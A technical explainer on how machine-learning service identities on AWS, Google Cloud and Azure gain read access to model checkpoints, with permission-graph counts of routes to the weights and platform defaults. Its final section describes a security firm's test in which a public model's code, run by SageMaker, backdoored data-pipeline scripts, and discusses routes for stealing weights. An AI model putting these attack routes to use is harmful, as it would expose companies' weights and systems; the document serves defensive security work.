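# Machine-learning service identities with read access to model checkpoints

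## Model checkpoints and the machine identities that read them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Training software writes checkpoints to storage during or after training. These files are usually read by notebooks, training jobs, evaluation programs and model servers, rather than opened by hand. Each of these programs runs under a service identity, which is an account or role that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies that train models on cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure give these identities permission to read the storage that holds the checkpoints. This permission often stays in force even when no job needs it.

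Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, so giving service identities read access to checkpoints raises the questions of how these identities add routes to the weights and how far a company can restrict their access before it disrupts research. A route is a chain of permissions through which a person or program can reach the weights.

### What a checkpoint contains

Checkpoints exist mainly so that long training runs can recover from failures. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways of saving models, training software usually saves the weights, the optimizer's parameters and other metadata to lasting storage at intervals, and reloads the latest snapshot after a failure. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, and it keeps running averages for each weight. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system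 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses for the same purpose. Its checkpoints also hold the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule.

The size of the weights is simple arithmetic. Weinmeister (2025), in *Scalable AI starts with storage*, a Google Cloud guide, gives the formula: the number of parameters (individual weights) times the precision, meaning the storage that each one takes up. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each:

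1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 TB

A full training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at about 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, because the file holds a weight and two optimizer averages for each parameter, at four bytes each. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives 980 GB for a model of the same size, or 14 bytes per parameter. An additional two-byte copy of the weights would account for the difference. At these ratios, a trillion-parameter model needs 12 to 14 TB per checkpoint.

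Only some programs that read a checkpoint need all of it. Training cannot restart without the optimizer state, which accounts for most of the file's size (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026). A program that only runs the model, or a thief who steals it, needs just the 2 TB of weights.

Some newer systems no longer save the whole model each time. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes one that skips the slow-changing layers at most saves and, after a failure, assembles a full checkpoint from the latest saved version of each layer. An access rule that let a recovering job read only the newest save would break recovery, because parts of the model are in older saves.

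### Why checkpoints sit in shared storage

Training software saves checkpoints to separate storage so that they survive if the machine that wrote them fails. On a cloud platform, that storage is usually a bucket, a named container of files in object storage (Azure calls it a "container"). The 2024 survey found that object stores had become widely adopted for checkpoints because they scale more easily than the alternatives. Meta instead uses its own distributed file system, Tectonic, and ByteDance's formal training jobs write to distributed or network file systems. Permissions work differently on these systems, but the same kinds of program need the files.

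The other reason is sharing. Weinmeister recommends keeping one central, versioned copy of each model, which a batch job, a live service and a managed endpoint can all read. This is sound engineering and keeps stray copies from piling up, but it also means that one bucket has many legitimate readers.

Copying the contents of that bucket is close to copying the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) listed only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Training an equivalent model would cost far more. RAND cited reported figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.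 The original developer also cannot restrict or monitor what the thief does with the copy.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, notes that access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them. It contrasts know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, with weights, which are a discrete digital artifact that a company can keep on secured servers. Controlling who reads one set of files is therefore at least tractable.

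### How a cloud platform handles a read request

An evaluation program on a rented cloud machine needs a credential before it can load a checkpoint from storage. It gets one from the metadata service, a local address that provides credentials for the identity attached to the machine. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, these credentials are temporary. AWS supplies new ones at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and its standard programming libraries fetch them automatically. The program then sends the storage service a request that names an action (read) and a resource (one file in one bucket), and the credential shows which identity is making the request.

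The platform checks the request against the customer's written policies. AWS (2025) documents the logic:

- The platform refuses every request by default, except those of the account's root user.
- A request succeeds only if some policy explicitly allows it.
- An explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every allowance.

A policy on the identity can grant access, as can a policy on the resource itself for most kinds of resource. Within a single customer account, one of the two is normally enough, so finding out which identities can read a checkpoint bucket requires checking both.

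None of this checks what the file will be used for. Encrypting the stored files adds limited protection here, because a job that uses encrypted data needs permission to decrypt it. *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, in the documentation for AWS's managed machine-learning service, describes adding the decryption permission to the same role that reads the data.

Short-lived credentials help because a stolen one soon stops working, but the permission behind them does not expire. As long as the identity keeps standing (always active) read access, the machine can get a new credential whenever the last one runs out. Google Cloud's tokens work for anyone who holds them, and the company warns that, by default, any code running on its machines can get one for the attached identity from the metadata service, even a process with the lowest local privileges.

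### How a service identity differs from a person's account

A service identity on Google Cloud has no password and cannot sign in through a browser, which is when users are usually asked for a second login factor, such as a code on a phone. Someone who obtains the identity's credentials therefore faces no such prompt.

A company closes an employee's account when the employee leaves, but a service identity belongs to no particular employee, so it isn't closed just because someone leaves. Google Cloud notes that these identities tend to gain access as engineers add features, and that customers may forget to revoke access that an application no longer needs.

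Many users and programs can share one identity. AWS's *Permissions management*, a guide now kept for historical reference, reports that many customers use a single execution role (the service identity under which a SageMaker notebook, job or model server runs) for training, data processing and model hosting. AWS calls this an easy way to get started and says that customers often split the role as they mature. While an identity is shared, it is hard to tell from the logs which program used it. Google Cloud's audit logs show the service identity but not the application that used it, and AWS notes that its log entries for SageMaker notebooks do not by default show which notebook was used.

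Timing is also little help in identifying suspicious reads, because a scheduler can start a job at any hour. A large read at three in the morning is unremarkable from a training job, though it would look odd from a researcher's own account.

### One model from training to release

SageMaker is a convenient example because AWS publishes the storage permissions that each kind of SageMaker job needs. AWS's *Permissions*, another guide that it now marks as historical, describes separate roles for the notebook, the jobs and model hosting, and the table follows that division. The table's row on experiment trackers is based on how such tools commonly work, since they are separate products with their own set-ups.

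| Stage | Software | Service identity | Access to checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Interactive notebook | Notebook execution role | Lists, reads, writes, deletes |
| Training | Training job | Job execution role | Writes |
| Resumption after a crash | New training job | Job execution role | Lists, reads, writes |
| Experiment tracking | Tracker's server | The job's role or the server's own identity | Writes; also reads and lists if the server handles the files |
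| Evaluation | Evaluation harness, run as a processing job | Job execution role | Lists and reads; writes results |
| Fine-tuning | Training job | Job execution role | Lists and reads the base model; writes the new one |
| Deployment | Deployment pipeline and model server | Pipeline identity and hosting role | Reads |

The notebook has the widest rights because researchers use this interactive document to run code, inspect half-trained models and launch further jobs. According to the *roleArn* entry in AWS's programming reference, SageMaker takes on the notebook's role for any request the notebook sends to other AWS services. AWS offers a sample policy for notebooks that launch jobs. By default it covers every bucket, but a customer can narrow it to named files.

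During training, SageMaker copies each new checkpoint from the machine's local folder to the bucket. The training role needs read access for recovery. According to AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, the service copies any existing checkpoints from the bucket back to the training machine at the start of a job, and *Resume training from a checkpoint* specifies that every machine in the new job receives them. A run that started from nothing and never failed would not need to read a checkpoint, but nobody can plan on that with a large model, so the training role normally has read access from the first day.

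Experiment trackers such as the open-source MLflow record the settings, measurements and output files of each run. In one common set-up, the training job writes the model file to the bucket under its own role, and the tracker stores only the file's address. In another, the tracker's server has its own storage access and passes files to and from users, which adds another identity that can read the weights.

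Evaluation may well account for more checkpoint reads than crash recovery does. An evaluation harness is a program that loads a checkpoint and runs a set of tests on it, often while training continues elsewhere. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to "reshard" a checkpoint, or re-split it to suit a different arrangement of processors. Over six months, they found 1,870 cases for resuming pre-training (about 5 percent of the total), 13,080 for moving a model from one training stage to the next, and 19,844 for evaluation (about 57 percent). The count covers only one company, and it leaves out loads that needed no resharding, so it understates ordinary restarts on unchanged hardware. Still, it suggests that a security team that associates checkpoints only with crash recovery will miss most of the programs that read them.

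Fine-tuning, which trains a base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, reads one checkpoint and produces others. Converting checkpoints can create still more. Before ByteDance had its current system, its engineers ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, re-split it and uploaded the result as a new file. Each job was another program with read access and left another copy to protect.

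Access is simpler at release because a model server, the program that answers users' requests, loads the weights when it starts and has no reason to change them. The narrow version of AWS's hosting policy permits reading a named file but not listing the bucket's contents. Weinmeister likewise advises giving the identities of production deployment pipelines only read access to the production bucket, and says data scientists might have write access only to development or experimentation buckets.

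At this stage, though, thousands of processors may load the same weights at once. Weinmeister cites a Google caching service that delivers up to a combined 2.5 TB per second, enough to transfer the 2 TB model in under a second. RAND argued in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is probably truer where data leaves the company's network than at the storage bucket, where multi-terabyte reads are routine.

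### How people reach weights through software

A researcher without read permission can still get at the weights through a run-as right, which is permission to start or change code that runs under another identity and so use that identity's access. On AWS, `iam:PassRole` lets its holder assign a role to a notebook or job. Google Cloud has an equivalent permission for attaching a service identity to a machine.

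AWS describes how a researcher using a SageMaker notebook signs in under a personal role whose main permission is to open the notebook environment. The notebook then runs under the execution role, which has permission to pass itself to a training job on other machines. The researcher's code can therefore read the bucket from both the notebook and the training job, although the bucket's permissions need to name only the execution role. Google Cloud describes the same effect for anyone who can log in to a machine or edit an automated pipeline that has a service identity attached. It concludes that an identity with full access to a sensitive bucket is effectively as valuable as the bucket.

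Sometimes an outsider needs no run-as right either, because a program with wide access will fetch things on request. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines this weakness as one where an entity without permission for an action can coerce a more privileged entity into performing it. In AWS's example, a company lets an outside cost-monitoring firm use a role in its account. Another customer of the firm learns or guesses the role's name, which is not a secret, and submits it as their own. The firm then opens the first company's data for that customer. AWS's remedy is a unique identifier for each customer, which the firm must include with every request to use the role.

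An experiment tracker could fail in the same way if its server could read a whole checkpoint bucket and returned any file a user named without checking that user's own rights. Restricting run-as rights would not prevent this, because the user would supply only a file name and never run code under the server's identity.

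## How one read permission becomes many routes to the weights

Because of run-as rights, a single entry in a bucket's policy can give dozens of people access to a model. The company can count these people by drawing the permissions as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The graph also shows how many people would lose access if the company removed a permission.

### People, identities and buckets as a graph

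The points (nodes) are people, service identities and buckets. The arrows (edges) are of two kinds:

- "Can read" leads from a person or service identity to a bucket.
- "Can run code as" leads from a person or service identity to a service identity.

A route is a chain of edges from a person to the bucket that holds the weights. It has zero or more "can run code as" edges, followed by one "can read" edge. The people who can reach the weights are those with at least one route, whether or not they appear in the bucket's policy.

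Security researchers drew similar graphs before cloud platforms were common. In *Heat-ray* (2009), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon mapped the accounts, computers and security groups of one large organization as a graph with about 350,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges. An edge meant that whoever controlled one node could control the next. *CloudLens* (2024) applies the idea to cloud permissions, with edges that link identities to each other and to data stores.

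A fixed procedure can find everyone with a route to the weights. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023), a tool that looks for unintended access on AWS, passes permissions along the edges from one identity to the next until nothing changes. The search also works backwards from a bucket. It starts with every identity that has a read edge to the bucket, adds any that can run code as an identity already on the list, and repeats until a pass adds no new ones.

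### An illustrative company

Suppose a company keeps its checkpoints in one bucket, and the bucket's policy lists three people and five service identities.

| Service identity | People who can run code as it | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 60 | All 40 trainers, including the 3 named people, and 20 others |
| Training | 40 | The trainers |
| Evaluation | 25 | 10 trainers, 5 other notebook users, 10 people in no other group |
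| Tracker | 4 | 2 trainers, 2 people in no other group |
| Deployment | 12 | Deployment engineers, in no other group |

Each person's right to run code as an identity makes one route, and so does each named person's own permission:

3 + 60 + 40 + 25 + 4 + 12 = 144 routes

Many people have several routes, so the number of people is smaller. The 60 notebook users already include every trainer and all three named people. Only the evaluators, tracker administrators and deployment engineers from outside that group add to the total:

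60 + 10 + 2 + 12 = 84 people

A reviewer who read only the bucket's policy would find three people on it.

### Why routes fall faster than people

If the company removes the notebook identity's right to read the bucket, 60 routes disappear and 84 remain (the match with the original number of people is a coincidence). The people who can still reach the weights are the trainers, the evaluators who are not trainers, the two outside tracker administrators and the deployment engineers:

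40 + 15 + 2 + 12 = 69 people

The number of routes has fallen by 42 percent, but the number of people with access has fallen by only 18 percent. Removing an identity's read permission removes one route for everyone who can run code as that identity, but a person loses access only if they have no other route. Of the 60 notebook users, 40 can still use the training identity and 5 others can use the evaluation identity, so 15 lose access.

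The same calculation for each entry in the policy, removed on its own, gives very uneven results:

| Read right removed | Routes removed | People who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 60 | 15 |
| Training | 40 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 25 | 10 |
| Tracker | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment | 12 | 12 |
| The 3 named people | 3 | 0 |

Removing only the training identity's read permission shuts out nobody, because every trainer also uses notebooks. Removing the notebook identity's permission as well cuts the number of people who can reach the weights from 84 to between 39 and 44, depending on how many of the named people and tracker administrators are also evaluators. A company that tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that the training identity hardly mattered.

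Dunagan and colleagues found the same problem at a much larger scale. In their original graph, 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen computers would each let an attacker who took them over reach more than 1,000 others. They tried removing administrator rights from 167 security groups, picked by multiplying each group's membership by the number of computers it controlled. That still left over 503 of those computers. Also restricting where powerful accounts could log in reduced the number to about 240. Their method, which chose removals by their effect on the whole graph, left 41. The data came from one company's office network in 2007, so the figures don't apply to checkpoint buckets, but overlapping routes make one-at-a-time removals less effective in any graph.

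Which count matters depends on the threat. If the worry is a stolen staff account, the number of people is the better guide, since one stolen account opens all of its owner's routes at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that each account has a 1 percent chance of theft in a year and that thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft among people who can reach the weights is then:

- 1 − 0.99^84 = 57 percent before the notebook loses its read right
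- 1 − 0.99^69 = 50 percent afterwards

The number of routes is a better measure of how many permissions the company has to review. Reducing the number of routes still helps when nobody loses access, because it leaves fewer permissions to get wrong.

### Longer chains

Every route in the example has at most one "can run code as" edge. Another such edge between two service identities can cancel the benefit of removing a read permission. If the notebook identity can start jobs as the training identity, which it may well need to do, all 60 notebook users can still reach the bucket through the training identity after the notebook identity loses its own read permission, and the number of people with access stays at 84.

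Google Cloud warns that such chains, in which each identity can impersonate the next, can cross from one project (its unit for grouping a customer's resources) into another. It also advises against granting run-as rights over a whole project, because those rights cover every service identity in it. In the example, one such grant could give an engineer five routes. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes a simulated company in which a developer should see only development data but reaches a production database because one role unintentionally leads to another.

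A chain of this kind contributed to the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. According to Hu and Khurshid, the role on a cloud machine had permission to take on a second role that could read the stored data.

Running code as another identity is also only one way to gain its access. Hu and Khurshid went through more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five:

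- getting the platform to grant an identity more permissions
- using one entity to change another's permissions
- joining a group or role that already has the permissions
- running code under another identity
- creating or resetting another identity's credentials

They condensed the operations into 219 patterns, 42 of which involve running code. The two-edge graph therefore leaves out, for example, an administrator who cannot read the bucket but can edit its policy. Any such administrator at the invented company would be in addition to the 84. A permission's name can also be misleading, since security researchers found a way to get from a "Viewer" role on Google's Vertex AI to root (full administrator) access on a machine.

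### What the platforms' own tools count

AWS (2025) introduced an analysis that lists which users and roles in a customer's organization can access a chosen bucket. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analysis combines the policies on identities and resources with organization-wide limits and reports the access that remains. For the invented company, it would list the eight names in the policy. The company would still need to find out who can run code under the five roles.

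Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview* describes an option in Google's equivalent that also shows who can impersonate each service identity in the results. The option is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, and is available only through the programming interface or the command line. It checks for six permissions, but Google's security guide for service identities lists nine, including the right to create a lasting key for an identity and the right to start an automated build. People who hold only those rights could be missing from the results.

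Independent tools have gaps too. Hu and Khurshid tested three on 500 AWS configurations that a language model wrote and they checked by hand. The tools missed between 12 and 26 percent of the unintended routes. They also missed the chains of five or more steps in both real company configurations. Hu and Khurshid's own tool found everything, but they built most of the test cases themselves and included only two real companies.

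A permission list can also be out of date about who can run code. On some Google Cloud machines, the platform checks a person's run-as right when they register a login key but not at later logins, so the person can keep access after losing that right. AWS checks role-passing permission when someone assigns a role to a notebook or job, not each time code runs under that role. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* notes that several Azure resources can share one identity. Anyone who can run code on any of those resources then has a route to that identity.

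### What the graph misses

The graph covers only people to whom the company has given permissions, so it has no node for a stranger whose code arrives inside a downloaded model or software package. That code runs with the access of whichever identity loads it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report*, updated in May 2026, includes the case of someone replacing a valid checkpoint with one that runs code when a production system loads it. Someone with permission to write to a bucket can therefore sometimes run code as any identity that loads files from it. A company can add "can write" edges for its own staff, but not for every outside author of a package its researchers install.

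Removing the notebook's read right would also stop a malicious package in a notebook from reading the checkpoints directly under the notebook's identity. This is a reason to remove it even though 45 of the notebook's 60 users would keep access by other means.

Copies of checkpoints cause a different kind of undercount. Once a job copies the weights to another bucket, that bucket's permissions determine who can read the copy, so a person with no route to the original may have one to the copy. Google Cloud lists several services that can create copies, including scheduled transfers, backup tools and exports of machine disks. It adds that backup identities often have broad read access, and that monitoring only direct reads can miss a transfer job. In theory, the company can correct the undercount by treating each copy as another bucket in the graph, provided it knows where all the copies are.

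The graph can include too many people if it leaves out rules that block access. A company may grant an identity read access and then block it with an explicit denial or a network boundary that refuses requests from outside. Google's Policy Analyzer ignores denials and some other limits, so it reports blocked access as if it worked. It can also miss people who do have access, because it ignores Google's older access lists, which can open a single file to someone whom the bucket's main policy leaves out.

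Permissions also change after the graph is drawn. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) looked for sets of permissions that recurred over time among service identities at a large Azure customer. Parisel found persistent patterns of growing access that a single snapshot did not show.

### Possible and likely routes

Permissions determine which routes are possible, but a route is likely only if someone also has a realistic opportunity and a reason to use it. The graph counts all 144 routes in the example equally, although a notebook user might need only a few lines of code, while a deployment engineer might need a colleague to approve any pipeline change.

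Dunagan and colleagues counted possible routes, whether or not anyone had used them. They first made the pessimistic assumption that people would keep logging in to the same computers, so an attacker who waited would eventually capture their credentials. They then tested the opposite assumption, that no login ever recurred and credentials vanished immediately after use. Even so, an attacker starting from a typical computer at the organization they studied could reach over 700 others within a day. At the time, they knew of no such attack on a large company's internal network.

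Records of past use help a company choose which rights to remove. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes internal access as a "possible access path" and separately flags roles and permissions that have gone unused for a set period. Unused rights are often the easiest to remove, but a training identity that has never needed to recover from a crash will also appear not to need its read access. An unused right can still be dangerous to keep, because a thief can use a permission that no legitimate job ever has. On Google Cloud, logs of who reads stored files are off by default, so a company that has not turned them on may have no record of which routes anyone has used.

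## What cloud platforms grant machine-learning jobs by default

In the example above, someone had written the bucket's policy on purpose. A company can also accept the identities that a cloud platform offers when a researcher opens a first notebook or starts a first job, with permissions that the platform's maker chose. These defaults differ between the three large clouds:

| | Amazon SageMaker AI | Google Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
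|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | The user's execution role, or the team's | Set separately from jobs | Stored storage key |
| Training job | The role named in the request, often the notebook's | Custom Code Service Agent | Stored storage key |
| Model server | The role named in the request | An account that Google manages | The server's own identity |
| Readable storage | Files with "sagemaker" in their name or tag; in some set-ups, every bucket | Training: Cloud Storage; serving: the model's files | The team's default storage account |
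| Replacement | Choose another role | Name a custom account for each job or deployment | Switch to identity-based access and disable the key |

Google has begun to call Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its documentation uses both names.

### The SageMaker execution role

SageMaker needs an execution role to open a customer's storage. When a customer creates this role in the AWS console, the console automatically attaches `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, a managed policy (a list of permissions that AWS writes and maintains). AWS calls these permissions "fairly broad".

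SageMaker groups a customer's users into a domain, and each notebook runs in a "space" within it. According to AWS's *Understanding domain space permissions and execution roles*, a private space uses the role of the user who created it, or the domain's role if that user has not been assigned one. A shared space uses a common role that every user in the domain can work under. By default, the logs record sessions in either kind of space under the name "SageMaker", but a customer can have them show the user's name instead.

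Training jobs and model servers run under whichever role the request names, which may be the notebook's role. A model server with the notebook's role can overwrite and delete files, although AWS notes that creating a model requires only permission to read them.

AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* explains that a notebook's start-up scripts run with full administrator rights and all the permissions of its execution role. Anyone who can edit those scripts and manage notebooks can therefore run code as that role without opening the notebook, and a search for `iam:PassRole` alone might miss them.

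### Why matching names is a weak boundary

The managed policy grants access to files mostly by name. A role with this policy can read, write and delete any file if the file's name or its bucket's name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" (AWS Glue is a data-preparation service). It can also list the contents of any bucket. The policy's full text, which AWS publishes, also allows the role to read any file, in any bucket, that a customer has labeled with a "SageMaker" tag set to "true".

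Suppose a company keeps its checkpoints in a bucket called `frontier-weights`, and no other policy applies:

| File | Can the role read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `frontier-weights/run7/model` | No | Nothing matches |
| `frontier-weights/sagemaker-export/model` | Yes | The folder is part of the file's name |
| `frontier-weights/run7/model`, tagged "SageMaker: true" | Yes | The tag matches |
| `sagemaker-studio-1234/run7/model` | Yes | The bucket's name matches |

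The naming rule lets a new set-up work immediately, because SageMaker gives the buckets it creates matching names. But a name doesn't indicate how sensitive a file is. If two projects in one account both use SageMaker's default buckets, each can read and delete the other's models. A researcher who copies a checkpoint into a folder with a matching name gives every role that has the policy access to it. Copying the file doesn't change any permissions, so an alert on permission changes would not catch it.

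The rule also covers buckets with matching names outside the customer's own account. An outside bucket must also grant the role access, so the policy alone does not open other companies' storage. But the policy would not stop a job from writing a checkpoint to an outside bucket that grants this access. For S3 Express, a faster kind of storage, the same policy limits access to the customer's own account.

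The managed policy can expose even a bucket whose name doesn't match, if another role can read it. The policy lets its holder start SageMaker jobs and pass them any role in the account that SageMaker is allowed to use. A notebook with this policy could therefore run code under a training role that reads `frontier-weights`. AWS's tightened sample policy for notebooks restricts storage access to named files but still allows the notebook to pass any role.

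An explicit deny in the bucket's policy would override the naming rule, but the company would have to exempt the training role and limit which roles a notebook can pass.

Customers cannot edit a managed policy. AWS sometimes adds permissions to one, and the additions apply to every role that has the policy. AWS says its services do not remove permissions from these policies, so that updates do not break customers' work.

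### SageMaker roles that can read every bucket

Some of AWS's ready-made options do not restrict S3 access by name. AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a one-step, single-user setup that creates one role for the domain, the user and any shared space. With the current version of Studio, SageMaker's working environment, that role also gets `AmazonS3FullAccess`, which covers every bucket in the account.

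This description comes from the edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers. AWS says it has corrected an earlier SageMaker default of this kind, so the page may be out of date, or the correction may not cover quick setup.

In June 2026, AWS introduced `AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess`, a managed policy that customers can attach to the roles that run jobs. It is not a default. The policy allows a job to read, write and list every bucket in the customer's account, and to decrypt stored files as it reads them. It gives no access to other accounts, but within the account it grants broader access than the older policy.

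AWS's sample policies for training, processing and tuning jobs, like its sample policy for notebooks, cover every bucket unless the customer narrows them. AWS describes a policy covering every bucket as the "minimum" for jobs that build models automatically.

### Replacing the SageMaker default

An administrator can assign a different role to a domain, a shared space or a single user, and a researcher can name a different role when starting a job. Changing the permissions on an existing role affects everyone who uses it, so if its users do different work, splitting the role is safer than removing permissions from it.

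AWS used to offer more help with writing narrow roles. Its Role Manager built them around a person's job and activities, but AWS's *Role Manager availability change* announces that the tool is closed to new customers. AWS suggests that customers instead create a new role with the broad managed policy, run normal work under it for 30 to 90 days, and then use an AWS tool to generate a narrower policy from logs of the role's activity.

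This is a sensible way to avoid disrupting research, but it leaves checkpoints exposed for one to three months, or longer if nobody finishes the work. AWS's sample role for machine-learning operations staff also includes `AmazonS3FullAccess`.

### Google's service agents and custom accounts

By default, Vertex AI runs a custom training job under the Custom Code Service Agent, a service identity that Google creates and manages so that Vertex AI can act in a customer's project. A custom-trained model's prediction container, which holds its model server, runs under a different Google-managed account. Google Cloud says this account can read the model files that the platform makes available to it, and tells customers not to rely on it for anything else.

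Google Cloud's default service agent for training jobs can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. Google Cloud gives this access as one reason for customers to supply their own identity. Security researchers have tested how far the default access extends.

According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM*, a service agent that handles batch predictions (large sets of requests that run together) can list, read, create, change and delete files, and can delete whole buckets. Google's predefined roles for Vertex AI apply across a project, so the agent would normally have access to a checkpoint bucket in the same project.

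Customers can change a service agent's permissions, but this does not affect what a custom model's prediction container can do, because the container runs under a different account. Restricting the service agent therefore leaves the container's access unchanged, as does giving the service agent access to a new bucket.

To change the container's access, the company has to create a custom service account and attach it. It can use one account for a training job and another for a deployed model. Many teams can then share a project while each team's jobs read only that team's bucket. Each choice applies to a single job or deployment, so a training job submitted without a custom account still runs under the service agent. Google Cloud handles access for its Workbench notebooks separately.

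Custom accounts have several limits:

- For batch predictions, the platform still opens storage as its own service agent, even if the customer has set a custom account.
- A project can use at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service. That may be enough for one per team, but not for one per experiment.
- Before a custom account can serve predictions, the customer must give the platform's service agent the Service Account Admin role on it. Anyone who gained control of the service agent could then use this role to gain the custom account's access too.

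### Azure's stored key

A team on Azure Machine Learning shares a workspace, which comes with a default storage account. According to Microsoft, the workspace uses a shared key to access that account by default, and anyone who has the key and can connect to the account can read the data. Microsoft describes the same default for hub-based projects in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

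The workspace and its machines also have managed identities, Azure's term for service identities whose credentials the platform manages. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* explains that Azure keeps the storage key in the workspace's key vault, a store for secrets. By default, the machines that run a job use their managed identity to get the connection details from the vault, and the job then opens the storage with the key. A company can instead store a SAS token, a signed web address that gives its holder access to files, in the vault.

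As a result, a list of who has permission to read the storage account can be badly misleading, because a job or researcher with the key can read the account without being on the list. A reviewer has to find out who can retrieve the key. Microsoft names three built-in roles that allow this: Contributor, Azure AI Developer and Azure Machine Learning Data Scientist. In the permission graph, everyone with one of these roles has a route to the storage. Anyone who has copied the key can keep using it until the company replaces it or turns off key access.

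Microsoft's alternative is identity-based access, which an administrator turns on in the workspace's settings. The administrator also has to disable key access separately on the storage account; otherwise, old copies of the key still work. With identity-based access, a notebook in the workspace opens storage as the person using it, and a job runs as either that person or the machine's managed identity. The company has to give each of them a storage role, which can be read-only for people who do not need to write.

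Identity-based access can still be broader than the work requires. Azure automatically gives a model server's default identity a role that can read, write and delete files, and Microsoft tells customers not to change this assignment manually. Customers can choose a different identity, but only when they create the server.

A cluster, the group of machines that runs jobs, can also have several managed identities. The code in a job selects which one to use, so giving the cluster a separate identity for each project does not stop one project's jobs from reading another's checkpoints.

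If several workspaces share a storage account, a setting called data isolation limits each workspace's identity to its own buckets. The setting is off by default for standalone workspaces, and customers can turn it on only when they create the workspace.

### What documentation can establish

Official documentation shows what a platform's maker intends to grant. Most of it has no publication date, so the dates below are those of the versions described, except where noted in the table. AWS's European edition and Microsoft's edition for China may differ from the global ones, although a June 2025 global version of the Microsoft guide describes workspace and cluster identities the same way.

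| Source | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Execution roles | 28 June 2026 |
| AWS | Text of the managed policy (European edition) | 5 April 2026 |
| AWS | Quick setup (European edition) | 5 June 2026 |
| AWS | New policy for jobs (European edition) | 4 June 2026 (policy introduced) |
| AWS | Role Manager (European edition) | 31 July 2026 |
| AWS | Roles for notebook spaces (European edition) | 9 June 2026 |
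| AWS | Administrator rights on notebooks | 3 August 2026 |
| AWS | Storage permissions for jobs | Undated |
| Google Cloud | Default and custom service accounts | 2 June 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Vertex AI roles | 12 March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Shared keys and identity-based access | 7 December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Data access by notebooks and jobs | 7 December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Managed identities (China edition) | 30 June 2026 |
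| Microsoft | Foundry hubs | Undated |

Documentation cannot show how customers configure their jobs. AWS, for instance, gave no figures for how many customers use one execution role across their jobs.

Older roles are especially easy to overlook. AWS's *AmazonSageMakerFullAccess* dates the managed policy to November 2017, so some roles that have it could be almost nine years old. Existing roles do not automatically change when AWS changes which policies it attaches to new ones. AWS told Role Manager's customers that the roles they had already created would keep working with their permissions intact. This avoids interrupting research, but a role that received too much access under an earlier default can keep it until someone at the company finds and changes it.

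## Researchers' tests of Amazon SageMaker roles

*Shadow Roles*, a 2025 study by the cloud security company Aqua, examined the roles that AWS services create for new customers. It found that some older execution roles created by SageMaker's quick setup could list, read and write files in any bucket in the customer's account. If a company kept checkpoints in that account, every notebook and model server using such a role could have accessed them, unless the bucket's policy denied the role access or the role lacked permission to decrypt the files.

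### A model that ran its author's code

Aqua tested what a stranger could do with such a role. It prepared a model of a kind anyone can publish on Hugging Face, a public repository, and included a code file. Such files normally define how a server loads a model and makes predictions. When Aqua imported the model, SageMaker ran the code under the execution role while loading it.

AWS Glue, the data-preparation service, keeps the scripts for its jobs in buckets. Aqua's code then altered scripts in every such bucket in the account to add a backdoor. The next run of an altered script would have given an attacker the credentials of the Glue job's identity.

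Even a careful user might not have prevented this. Hugging Face's software library has a setting that stops it from running code supplied with a model, but SageMaker ran the file even with the setting enabled, because the setting does not control SageMaker's model server.

A permission graph omits outsiders such as the model's author. An evaluation team that compares public models with its own takes this risk each time it loads a public model under a role that can also read the company's checkpoints.

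Aqua's code altered files and did not copy any weights. The role could also read every bucket, so copying an unprotected checkpoint would have needed no further permission. It would have involved moving far more data, though, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB and a script is a small text file. The test does not show whether a company would notice a transfer of that size. The network might not block the transfer, because notebooks created through quick setup have internet access unless the customer configures the network differently, according to *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*, an analysis by another security company, SentinelOne.

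Aqua also described a route that starts outside the machine-learning services. The default role for Glue jobs had `AmazonS3FullAccess`, so a data engineer who could edit those jobs could read any bucket in the account. Aqua considered this route more realistic for an insider, since an outsider would usually need wider access first. A reviewer who checked only the checkpoint bucket's policy would not see that these engineers could read the checkpoints.

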